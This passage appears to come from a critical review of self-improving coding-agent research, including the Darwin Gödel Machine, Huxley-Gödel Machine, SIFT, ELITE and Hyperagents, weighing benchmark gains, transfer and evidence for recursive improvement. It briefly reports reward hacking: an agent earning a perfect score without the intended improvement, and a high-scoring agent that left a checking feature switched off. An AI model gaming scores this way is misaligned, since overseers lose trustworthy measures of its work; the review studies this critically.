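The most direct sign of a better improver is the proportion of its children that can still edit code. In the full SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 children (51.3%) could, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the control. This proportion measures the agents that the improver produces, whereas a benchmark score measures how well an agent repairs other people's software. If each child is an independent trial, the margin of error on the 19-point difference is about 15 points. The true margin is probably wider because children of the same parent can share a weakness.

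The control would have needed about 126 iterations to produce 41 working children at its own success rate. The full system therefore had more agents to build on and more chances to find a good one.

The run without an archive also produced 26 working children out of 80 (32.5%), although its agents did modify themselves. Self-modification alone therefore doesn't raise the proportion. The result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because those agents hardly improved as programmers and so wouldn't be expected to break their code less often. The share for the greedy run, which the paper omits, would help test this explanation. That run's best agent scored 39.7%, so if coding skill protects against broken children, the run's share of working children should have been well above 32.5%.

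Another possible explanation is that the improvers in the full run and the control worked on different code, and some code is easier to edit without breaking it. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give g₀ and a later agent the same code and proposals and count how many working children each produces.

The measure is also easy to satisfy. A child that works may be no better than its parent, and an improver could reach 100% by changing only comments. The full run did more than that, since it also found higher-scoring agents, but the share of working children alone shows only that later improvers broke agents less often.

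### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each search and tested it with other models and on the other benchmark. The table compares each of these agents with the starting agent under the same conditions. They don't name the model used for the tests on the other benchmark, but the starting agent's scores match those for o3-mini on Polyglot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench.

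| Search that produced the agent | Test | Model | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Probably o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 points |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, full benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 points |
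| Polyglot | Polyglot, full benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 points |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 points |

The agent from the SWE-bench search transferred well to other models. Its gain over the starting scaffold was larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search. In the starting scaffold, the newer model did no better than the older one, which suggests that the scaffold limited both. The gain with o3-mini was much smaller, only slightly above its 9-point margin of error. The tests changed only the model, and some or all of the tasks had guided the search.

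The Polyglot result is the stronger evidence, because it involved new tasks, five new programming languages and apparently a different model. The agent that the DGM developed on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as many as the 16.5 gained by the agent it developed on Polyglot itself. This may be because tools for viewing and editing parts of files are useful in both kinds of work.

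The agent from the Polyglot search transferred poorly. With either Claude model, it solved about three more tasks out of 225 than the starting agent, a gain of about 1 point, which is well within the margin of error of about 9 points. On SWE-bench, it solved nine more tasks out of 200, and that gain of 4.5 points is also within the margin.

One possible reason is that the search mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the starting scaffold and the Claude models did not. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unmodified starting agent solved 32.0% of the full Polyglot benchmark. With o3-mini, the agent solved only 30.7% after the whole search.

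Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points suggest improvements that generalize across models. The figures don't support this. The paper reports these gains in an appendix and the much better SWE-bench results in the main text. Sakana AI mentions only the SWE-bench results when it calls the improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable" and denies that they are overfitted to a model or task.

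In another test, the researchers ran a search that used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better in Python than the agent from the all-language search. It did worse in the other languages, but still scored far above the starting agent and Aider. The improvements therefore don't depend on Python, but the tasks in the other languages were also short exercises from the same collection.

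The original DGM failed on two tasks outside programming. *Hyperagents* reports five runs in which its median test score was 0.0 both for predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and for designing reward functions to train a simulated robot. These scores are weak evidence about the system's potential, because the prompt for proposing changes is about coding and the starting agent couldn't produce paper decisions in the required format. When researchers rewrote the prompt for each domain, the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348. The search method can therefore work outside programming, but people had to adapt it.

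The claim of generality is well supported within programming for the agent from the SWE-bench search, but poorly supported for the agent from the Polyglot search. In another appendix, Zhang and colleagues say they expect some adaptation to particular tasks and consider it desirable, because repairing a large Python project and writing a short program call for different scaffolds. This is reasonable, but it fits badly with the main text's statement that the gains reflect "general skill acquisition" rather than overfitting.

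### Does a better coder make a better improver?

Zhang and colleagues only assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. Sakana AI treats this assumption as a finding, writing that better performance on coding challenges "means it has also gotten better at improving itself".

A connection is plausible because an editing tool that prevents mistakes in Django should also prevent mistakes in the agent's own code. The full SWE-bench run produced a higher proportion of working child agents, which is consistent with this.

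However, the assumption covers only part of the improver's work, because o1 chooses the changes throughout the run. An agent that became excellent at carrying out proposals would still receive them from the same model with the same prompt.

The Polyglot transfer results raise a more serious doubt about whether a better improver explains the self-modifying run's 10-point lead over the fixed-improver control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes in that search, so the scores with Claude are the relevant evidence about the improver, and they hardly rose.

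One explanation is that the best agent's improvements helped Claude with self-modification but not on Polyglot, in which case the coding score is a poor measure of an improver. Another is that agents elsewhere in the archive were better improvers than the final one. A third is that the 10-point advantage had little to do with better improvers. The paper's data are not enough to show which explanation is right, but all three conflict with the idea that a rising Polyglot score shows growing skill at self-modification.

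In the separate experiment on imaginary tool calls, an agent earned a perfect score without making the intended improvement, which is a more general warning about relying on scores. Wang and colleagues later found a mismatch between coding scores and the capacity for further improvement in agents of this kind. The assumption that the two go together is even less plausible in other fields. As *Hyperagents* points out, an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

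### The Darwin Gödel Machine on the five conditions

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Met | Agents rewrote the code that wrote later changes, although the step that proposed changes stayed fixed |
| Persistence | Met | The archive kept every working agent, and later iterations built on them |
| Generality | Partly met | One agent's gains held with other models and on another coding benchmark, while the other agent's gains mostly did not |
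| Autonomy | Partly met | The system proposed and wrote its changes, while people fixed the prompt for proposals, the benchmark and the selection rules |
| Sustained returns | Partly met | The full system beat a fixed-improver control on both benchmarks, but with few runs and unequal costs |

The DGM and the Self-Taught Optimizer are both rated "partly met" on sustained returns, but on different evidence. The Self-Taught Optimizer has a comparison from the same start but no fixed-improver control, and the DGM has the reverse. On SWE-bench alone, the DGM's rating would be close to "not tested", because the gap only just exceeds its margin of error. The three Polyglot runs and the higher proportion of working children make "partly met" more reasonable.

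The verdict on meta-level change is also a matter of judgement. A reader who considers the choice of changes the most important part of the improver could lower it to "partly met". But the agents could rewrite the code that carries out those changes, and at least the new editing tools probably affected later rounds.

On autonomy, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes the DGM and its successors for keeping the evaluation criterion fixed and outside the loop. It argues that this exposes them to reward hacking and to benchmarks that become too easy. But the control runs depend on a fixed criterion, because the scores of 50.0% and 39.0% would not have been comparable if each version of the search had chosen its own tests.

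### "Endless innovation" and the progress curve

The abstract describes the DGM as a step on a path that "unfolds into endless innovation", and the introduction refers to a "self-accelerating trajectory". Sakana AI writes of systems that could "learn and innovate forever". These phrases mostly describe a hoped-for future rather than the experiment, but both texts present the experiment as progress towards that future.

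The gains on SWE-bench slowed instead of accelerating. Agent 24 scored 40.5%, so if the agents are numbered in order of creation, the search had gained at least 20.5 points by iteration 24, or about 0.85 per iteration. It gained at most 9.5 points in the remaining 56 iterations, or about 0.17 per iteration. Agent 24's descendants added less than half as much as the search had already gained, although Zhang and colleagues describe agent 24 as leading to an "explosion of innovations".

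The remaining tasks may have been harder, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the improvers had stopped getting better, but the run provides no evidence of acceleration. The "continuous increase in performance" in the paper's conclusion is partly a result of how progress was measured, because the main curve tracks the best score in the archive so far, which cannot fall.

Sakana AI also says the control confirms experimentally that self-modification "speeds up its own learning", but the control supports a weaker claim. The self-modifying system scored higher than the control after the same number of iterations, and Zhang and colleagues report that the control's gains tapered off sooner. Gains that last longer than a fixed improver's are a form of sustained returns, but they don't show acceleration.

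Zhang and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss the system's limits than they are in the abstract. They leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They acknowledge that the underlying model's abilities limit the system, and that the fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive may hold back any acceleration. They write that if agents could rewrite those rules, finding ones that work as well could take exponentially more computing. They also note that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, which would leave less for this kind of search to gain there.

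Later results show that performance depends heavily on the model. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) began their search with an agent that scored 50.8% on 60 Polyglot tasks using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That starting score was higher than any the DGM reached on Polyglot in 80 iterations of rewriting, where its three runs ended at about 40%, though the tasks and starting scaffolds may differ.

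The DGM's lead author has since stated the limit more directly in *Hyperagents*, which presents a successor whose agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Even for that system, the paper's November 2026 version says the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement" and describes such improvement as a long-term motivation.

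## October 2025 onward: does a better score make a better improver?

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) both use benchmark scores to decide which agent writes the next edit. That makes sense only if agents that code better also tend to have better descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (October 2025) and found only a weak connection. Their group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia includes Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine.

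### Judging an agent by its descendants

Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. In a search where agents rewrite themselves, an agent's clade consists of the agent, its children, their children and so on. Wang and colleagues define clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected quality of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over all agents a′ in the final clade of a.

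U(a′) is the true success rate of agent a′ on the benchmark. The expectation averages over all the ways the rest of the search could go, so CMP depends on the search rules and the remaining budget as well as on the agent.

Nobody can know this value during a search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

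Suppose that agents A and B each have two children, and that each of the six agents has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | 45% |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 65% |

A has the better score, but B has better descendants. For the next edit, SICA's rule favours A and the DGM's formula makes A 1.9 times as likely to be chosen as B, while HGM favours B.

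The estimate has two limitations. Before A and B had children, each clade contained one agent, so HGM would have favoured A as well. The estimate is also an average, whereas CMP concerns the best agent in the clade. HGM partly corrects for this by testing strong agents more often, which pulls the average towards the best agent's score.

### How the search works

The DGM tests each new agent on many tasks immediately. At each step, HGM either creates an agent or tests an existing one on a single task. It creates one whenever the number of agents is no higher than N^0.6, where N is the number of task attempts so far. After 800 attempts, that gives about 55 agents with an average of 15 attempts each. At the DGM's usual 60 tasks per working agent, 800 attempts would cover about 13 agents.

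To choose a parent, HGM draws a random success rate for each agent from a Beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + solved) and τ(1 + failed), where "solved" and "failed" are totals for the agent's clade. The agent with the highest draw writes the next edit. Draws vary widely for clades with few results, so agents from those clades are sometimes chosen. τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows during the run and makes later choices less random. HGM chooses which agent to test next in the same way, but uses each agent's own results instead of its clade's.

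### How well scores predict descendants

After running all three methods, Wang and colleagues compared each agent's predicted value with the score of its best descendant. The predicted value was the agent's own benchmark score for SICA and the DGM, and the clade estimate for HGM. To avoid predicting a result from itself, they removed the agent's own results and the entire branch that contained its best descendant. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The weighted correlations count predictions more heavily when they are based on more task attempts.

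| Prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score, DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate, HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score explained between 8% and 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, based on the squared correlations. The clade estimate explained 39% and 61% by the weighted figures, but its advantage on SWE-bench almost disappears without the weighting.

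The correlations in the table are less directly comparable than they look, because they apparently come from three different family trees, one for each method. A fairer test would calculate both predictions for the same agents, but the paper doesn't report one. Because the test removes a branch, the clade estimate exists only for agents with at least two children. Agents with many descendants also have more chances that one of them will get a high score by luck. Finally, the test leaves out the number of children, which the DGM's selection formula takes into account.

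The correlations for an agent's own score are still all positive, so a high score is some evidence of good descendants, but not enough to treat the two as the same.

### Scores and computing cost

Wang and colleagues gave the three methods the same starting agent, the same models and a maximum of 800 task attempts.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
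| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Run failed early | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, or about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The Polyglot scores are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, which would make HGM's lead there two tasks as well. With leads this small and only one reported score for each method, these results don't show that HGM finds better agents.

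The savings in computing are much larger. The DGM used 2.4 times as many CPU-hours on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot. Both methods were allowed the same number of task attempts, so much of the saving probably comes from running edits and tests in parallel, without processors waiting for each other, and the choice of parents may have contributed little.

A later comparison supports this reading. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues, who include several of HGM's developers, ran each method three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks. HGM averaged 88.3% and the DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task. HGM took 16 hours and the DGM took 43. When each method was run once with a second model, the DGM scored slightly higher.

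Wang and colleagues also ran a larger search, with 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold, solved one fewer of these 207 tasks with the same model, scoring 39.6%.

The abstract's claim of "human-level performance" refers to a different comparison, in which HGM's agent scored 57.3% on all of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5 and SWE-agent scored 56.7% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Because the models differ, these scores don't show which scaffold is better. The comparison with GPT-5 mini supports the more modest claim that the search matched a good human design.

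### The theorem about the Gödel machine

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also contains a theorem: access to the true CMP values is sufficient to implement a Gödel machine. It depends on assumptions that make the problem much simpler than Schmidhuber's original one:

- Only the final agent's quality counts, with no rewards along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task never depends on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
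- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

The proof also assumes that the machine has full access to the utility function. At each step, the machine keeps either the current parent or its newest child as the next parent. When the budget runs out, it returns one of the last two agents. Each option's CMP is then the expected quality of the final agent if the machine chooses that option. Choosing the option with the higher CMP is therefore the best possible decision, which is what the Gödel machine's proof would establish.

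The theorem assumes perfect foresight instead of perfect proofs, which is just as hard to obtain. HGM estimates CMP from a pooled success rate on past tests, and the paper gives no bound on the estimate's error. The subtitle's "approximation of the optimal self-improving machine" describes what the estimate is meant to do, not a guarantee about HGM's results.

### Good improvers and good starting points

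Wang and colleagues describe metaproductivity as a measure of an agent's ability to improve itself. But an agent can have good descendants because it edits well or because its code is easy to improve. Let G(s, I) again be the average gain when improver I works on agent s. In a self-modifying search, each agent a edits its own code, so we only observe G(a, a). CMP combines the results of a series of these steps, so it can't separate the two causes.

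Clades would differ even in a search with a fixed improver, because some agents have tidier code or more obvious faults to repair.

Better information can have the same effect. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues kept HGM's rule for choosing parents but gave the editing agent more to compare, such as two of its own attempts or another lineage's attempt at the same task. They attribute the benefit to more accurate diagnosis rather than a stronger editor.

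The HGM paper's own example of a changed improver is also weak. Wang and colleagues present an agent that they say performs several self-modifications in one step. The printed function identifies errors and returns messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module", but it doesn't carry out the repairs, as is noted in its comments.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes by reanalysing the DGM's published runs. If better agents made better edits, the gain from an edit should have grown with the parent's quality. The estimated slope of gain against parent quality was −0.15, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.02. The analysis measured quality and gain on separate halves of the tasks so that a lucky score for the parent would not look like a decline in its child. The average gain also fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

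The agents may still have become better editors despite these findings, because stronger parents have fewer faults left to repair. But the findings remove the simplest explanation for the DGM's lead over its fixed-improver control, which is that better agents found increasingly large improvements.

The runs did differ in the share of edits that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, this share rose from 43% in the first half of the self-modifying run to 55% in the second. In the control, where the starting agent wrote every edit, it fell from 42% to 23%. In a statistical model of these results, a parent score 10 points higher was associated with a 61% drop in the odds of a working child when the editor was fixed, and with a rise of about a third when agents edited themselves.

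Later agents therefore seem to have been better at editing later agents' code without breaking it. One plausible reason is that the starting agent's editing tool works on whole files, which becomes riskier as an agent's code grows. Without a comparison in which earlier and later agents start from the same code, it is unclear whether later agents were better editors in general or only better suited to code like their own.

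For the earlier systems, a rising benchmark score now counts for less as evidence of sustained returns. SICA's verdict remains "not tested", because it had little evidence beyond its score. The DGM's remains "partly met", because it rests on the control, but the best-supported benefit is that edits became more reliable, and there is no sign that they became more valuable. The Self-Taught Optimizer's verdict is also unchanged, because Zelikman and colleagues had compared improvers directly and already warned that task skill and skill at self-improvement don't always go together.

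### Guiding the search with a model's opinion

If benchmark scores are costly and imperfect guides, a search could use another signal, such as a language model's judgment. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) describe SIFT, which shows a language model the source files of a new agent and an existing one and asks which is likely to perform better. The model doesn't see any benchmark tasks or results.

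Each new agent goes through up to ten such comparisons. A statistical model then assigns every agent i a strength θᵢ, chosen so that the probability of i beating j is θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ), and ranks the agents by strength. With the settings in the paper, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

e^(−(judge rank + score rank))/(1 + v),

where the best rank is 0 and v is the number of times the agent has already been a parent. A drop of one place in either ranking cuts the chance to 37% of what it was. The benchmark therefore still has as much influence as the judge, but the search can build on an agent before its tests finish. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6.

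On the full Polyglot benchmark, SIFT raised the DGM's starting agent from 14.2% to 35.1% with o3-mini, and three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The DGM had reached 30.7%, but a different model wrote its edits, so SIFT without the judge is a fairer control. That control scored 29.8%, lower than all four runs with the judge, but it was run only once, which makes the comparison less reliable.

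The judge was most useful for spotting false gains. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the starting agent solved 14 of the 50 search tasks. Fu and colleagues then tested selected agents three times on all 89 tasks.

| Agent | Search tasks | Average on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Highest score, search without the judge | 19 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
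| Highest score, search with the judge | 19 of 50 | 25.0 of 89 |
| Judge's favourite, search with the judge | 18 of 50 | 32.7 of 89 |

Both agents with the highest search scores had solved five more tasks during the search, but that gain disappeared on the full benchmark. The agent the judge ranked highest kept its advantage there. The judge had found that the higher-scoring rival's code left a new checking feature switched off by default and included a rewritten tool that was likely to cause trouble. A weaker judge still ranked the agents well overall but was no better than chance at ordering the five it ranked highest.

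Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that evolving a scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1 did no better than simple ways of using more compute per task with a similar budget. On two sets of games, by contrast, evolution tailored to each task beat a search baseline by 80% and 11%.

SIFT doesn't solve the mismatch that Wang and colleagues identified. Fu and colleagues checked whether the judge's ranking predicted an agent's own score, and found a rank correlation of 0.68 on Polyglot, but they did not systematically check whether it predicted the scores of the agent's descendants. They describe one case in which the judge favoured a lower-scoring agent whose child became the best in the search, but that could be luck. Their control removes the judge but still lets the improver change, so it doesn't test recursion.

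### Improving without a benchmark

Ren and colleagues went further and removed benchmark results from the search. Their method, Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE), runs for ten generations. In each one, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and the agent makes each in a separate copy of itself. Scripts discard copies that fail basic checks, such as whether the code compiles. The agent then reads the remaining copies and combines the compatible changes into one successor, which must pass a stricter set of checks.

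The table shows success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The DGM and HGM used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. No method used the other two benchmarks. The last row is a control in which the system kept whichever of the seven copies did best on 30 Pro tasks, instead of combining them.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
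| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, selecting by score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

Almost all of the gain on SWE-bench Pro persisted without benchmark selection. ELITE's gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller (9.3 and 5.3 points), while the DGM's and HGM's were close to zero. ELITE's advantage on SWE-bench Verified is only four or five tasks out of 50, but every ELITE run beat every DGM and HGM run. ELITE's three runs scored 72% to 74%, the DGM's 62% to 64%, and HGM's 62% to 68%. An ELITE search cost about $8, compared with $45 for the DGM and $30 for HGM, although the methods had different stopping rules.

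The other methods may have overfitted to the Pro tasks. The control supports this, since selecting by score helped on those tasks and hurt on the others, but it was a single run. ELITE also gained far more on Pro than elsewhere, without ever using results from Pro. Part of the difference must therefore come from the tasks, which apparently left more room for a better scaffold.

Some form of checking was still essential. Without the scripts, the final agents averaged 59.4% on Pro and scored well below the starting agent on the other two benchmarks. In one run, six of the first seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%.

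Most of the improvement in that run required no recursion. The original agent wrote the first accepted successor, which scored 81.7%, so four fifths of the total gain came before any improved agent had written a successor. The next four successors added only 5 points, with two declines.

In a run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, most of the gain came instead from later rounds. The first accepted successor raised the Pro score from 71.7% to 73.3%, and the sixth reached 83.3%. The total gain was only seven tasks out of 60. Ren and colleagues report no fixed-improver control for either run, so an unchanged improver might have done as well.

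*SelfSearch*, which also searches without a benchmark reward, does include such a control, in which the starting agent could still read the records of earlier rounds. Keeping the starting agent as the improver lowered the score by 1.7 and 2.9 points with the two models, while removing the records but letting the improver change lowered it by 2.1 and 2.9. Access to the records therefore helped at least as much as a newer improver did.

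## 2026: editable improvement procedures and the limits of a fixed model

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents rewrote the code that carried out each change, but o1 decided what to change, and the search could not edit o1's prompt. *Hyperagents*, a March 2026 paper revised in November, describes a successor without this restriction.

### An improver that can edit all of itself

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the benchmark tasks, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. The initial task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. The initial meta agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and its prompt is a single instruction to "modify any part of the codebase". It can also look up earlier results and see how many iterations remain.

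The DGM's equation for a child included o1's diagnosis, D(p, ℓ). In the new system, a parent p produces its child c without it:

c = p(p, A; θ),

where A is the archive of earlier agents and their results. The parent now has to work out for itself what needs changing, and it can improve how it does so.

The language model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing parent agents is also fixed, except in one side experiment that started with random choice and let agents rewrite the rule. Averaged over two domains, the best agents in that experiment scored 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. The differences were not statistically significant, and they provide no evidence that the agents could design a better search than the researchers had.

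### Four domains and two controls

The researchers ran each method five times and report medians. On Polyglot, with the DGM's models and number of iterations, the score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The DGM had reached 38.0% on the search tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark. An editable improver therefore brought no advantage in programming, although it did not use the DGM's coding advice.

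In a second domain, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In a third, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, which had to walk forward in the training task and raise its torso as high as possible in the test task. The researchers kept a fourth domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, for a transfer test.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
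|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improver | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM, with its prompt rewritten for each domain | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system beat both controls in both domains (p < 0.05). With five pairs of runs, an exact one-sided test can give p < 0.05 only if the full system wins every pair, and a two-sided test cannot give it. The full system's lead over the customized DGM was not significant.

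The zero scores on paper decisions exaggerate the benefit of self-modification. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the format the scoring code required. Guessing in the right format would have scored about 0.5, since one agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time. The full system therefore scored about 0.2 higher than guessing would have. The fixed improver's zero mostly shows that it rarely solved the formatting problem.

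With robot rewards, the fixed improver achieved about half of the full system's gain. Even this comparison may be unfair to the fixed improver, because the search covered both domains at once. An agent that failed a short preliminary test in one domain got no further testing in either, so the formatting problem could also have held back work on robot rewards.

### An improved improver in an unfamiliar domain

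The transfer test is stronger evidence, because it compares improvers from the same starting point. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots, choosing those whose descendants had improved most. They then separated its task agent from its meta agent and tested the parts on mathematics grading. In each test, one meta agent worked for 50 iterations without changing itself. The researchers measured the gain as

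imp@50 = test score of the best agent produced − test score of the agent it started from,

using separate validation questions to pick the best agent.

| Parts taken from the earlier run | Gains in the five runs, sorted | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
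| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

When paired with the original task agent, evolved meta agents led to scores of at least 0.55, and the original meta agent led to scores of at most 0.13. The evolved meta agents had therefore learned something useful in a domain they had never worked on. The researchers credit features such as a record of scores across iterations and a memory file for lessons. In one entry, the agent noted that its previous change had made it accept 94% of papers, and planned a correction. The researchers did not remove these features one at a time to measure their effects.

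Formatting matters here too, because the original task agent scored zero for answers that the scoring code could not read. ProofAutoGrader, a grader with a single human-written prompt, scores 0.670 on the same questions. The evolved improvers' large advantage may have come mainly from noticing and repairing a broken output format, after which the language model could already grade reasonably well. In a harder test, an evolved meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader. After 200 iterations, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. The paper's main text has no matching run with the original meta agent, so it is unclear how much the evolved one contributed.

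There is little evidence that the benefit compounds. When the meta agents could keep changing during a 200-iteration run on mathematics, those that started with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. The evolved improver helped the search early on, but the original largely caught up once it could modify itself. The researchers also report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations.

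These results show what the systems from 2023 to 2025 lacked. Gödel Agent started from scratch on every benchmark, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent's later versions were not tested as improvers. The DGM's transfer tests used finished task agents, so they did not show whether its agents had become better improvers outside coding. *Hyperagents* reports a median gain of zero for agents moved from the customized DGM to mathematics grading.

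The closest precedent was the Self-Taught Optimizer's transfer test on five small algorithmic problems. The hyperagents moved much further from their original domains, and each of the five did well. But both experiments measured only how well an improver improves task programs, not how well it improves another improver.

### Tuned scaffolds on unseen tasks

A scaffold adapted to its search tasks may be useless on other tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier studies that gains often shrink or vanish on new tasks.

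In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for evolving a scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the evolved scaffolds scored 63.2% on the final test, the same as the starting scaffold. With 34 tasks and two runs per model, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points, but a large one is unlikely.

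Scaffold changes learned on one benchmark can lower scores on another. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four methods learn from 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and tested the results on DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 software tasks. The unmodified scaffold solved 73.2% of them. Meta-Harness lowered this by 4.1 points, two other methods raised it by 0.3, and the paper's own method, also called TransHarness, raised it by 3.2. Each of these differences is within the margin of error, but TransHarness also produced a gain in all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark tested. It adds advice that appears only in certain situations, such as a reminder to check the requirements before submitting. When it learned from only 25 or 50 tasks instead of 100, it lowered the score.

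The same paper has a formula that helps to explain why such gains are harder to achieve with good agents. If an agent solves a fraction p of the tasks, and a new scaffold rescues a fraction r of its failures but breaks a fraction q of its successes, the net gain is

Δ = (1 − p)r − pq.

This is positive only if q is less than r(1 − p)/p. The DGM's starting agent solved 20% of its tasks, so a change could break successes at almost four times the rate at which it rescued failures and still raise the score. For an agent that solves 73.2%, a change must break successes at less than 0.37 times the rate at which it rescues failures. Several of the systems from 2023 to 2025 started from weak agents, whose scores even a careless change could raise.

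Lessons transfer better when a method keeps general ones apart from specific ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) stores them separately and loads only the general lessons on a new benchmark. When it evolved on one of two secure-programming benchmarks and was tested on the other, its score rose from 42.9% to 57.1% in one direction and from 46.7% to 70.0% in the other. Meta-Harness fell below the starting scores in both directions. The percentages are consistent with sets of only 28 and 30 tasks, so Meta-Harness's losses may amount to one task and three tasks.

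Scaffolds can also carry over to another model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%. The studies from 2026 support partial transfer. Some methods produce gains of a few points on unseen tasks and some produce none, and a large gain on the search tasks poorly predicts whether a method will improve results on unseen ones.

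### The case for an eventual ceiling

Researchers also disagree about whether rewriting a scaffold can go on paying off while the model stays fixed. In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argued that a fixed model guarantees a ceiling eventually but says little about what happens before the agent reaches it. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights.)

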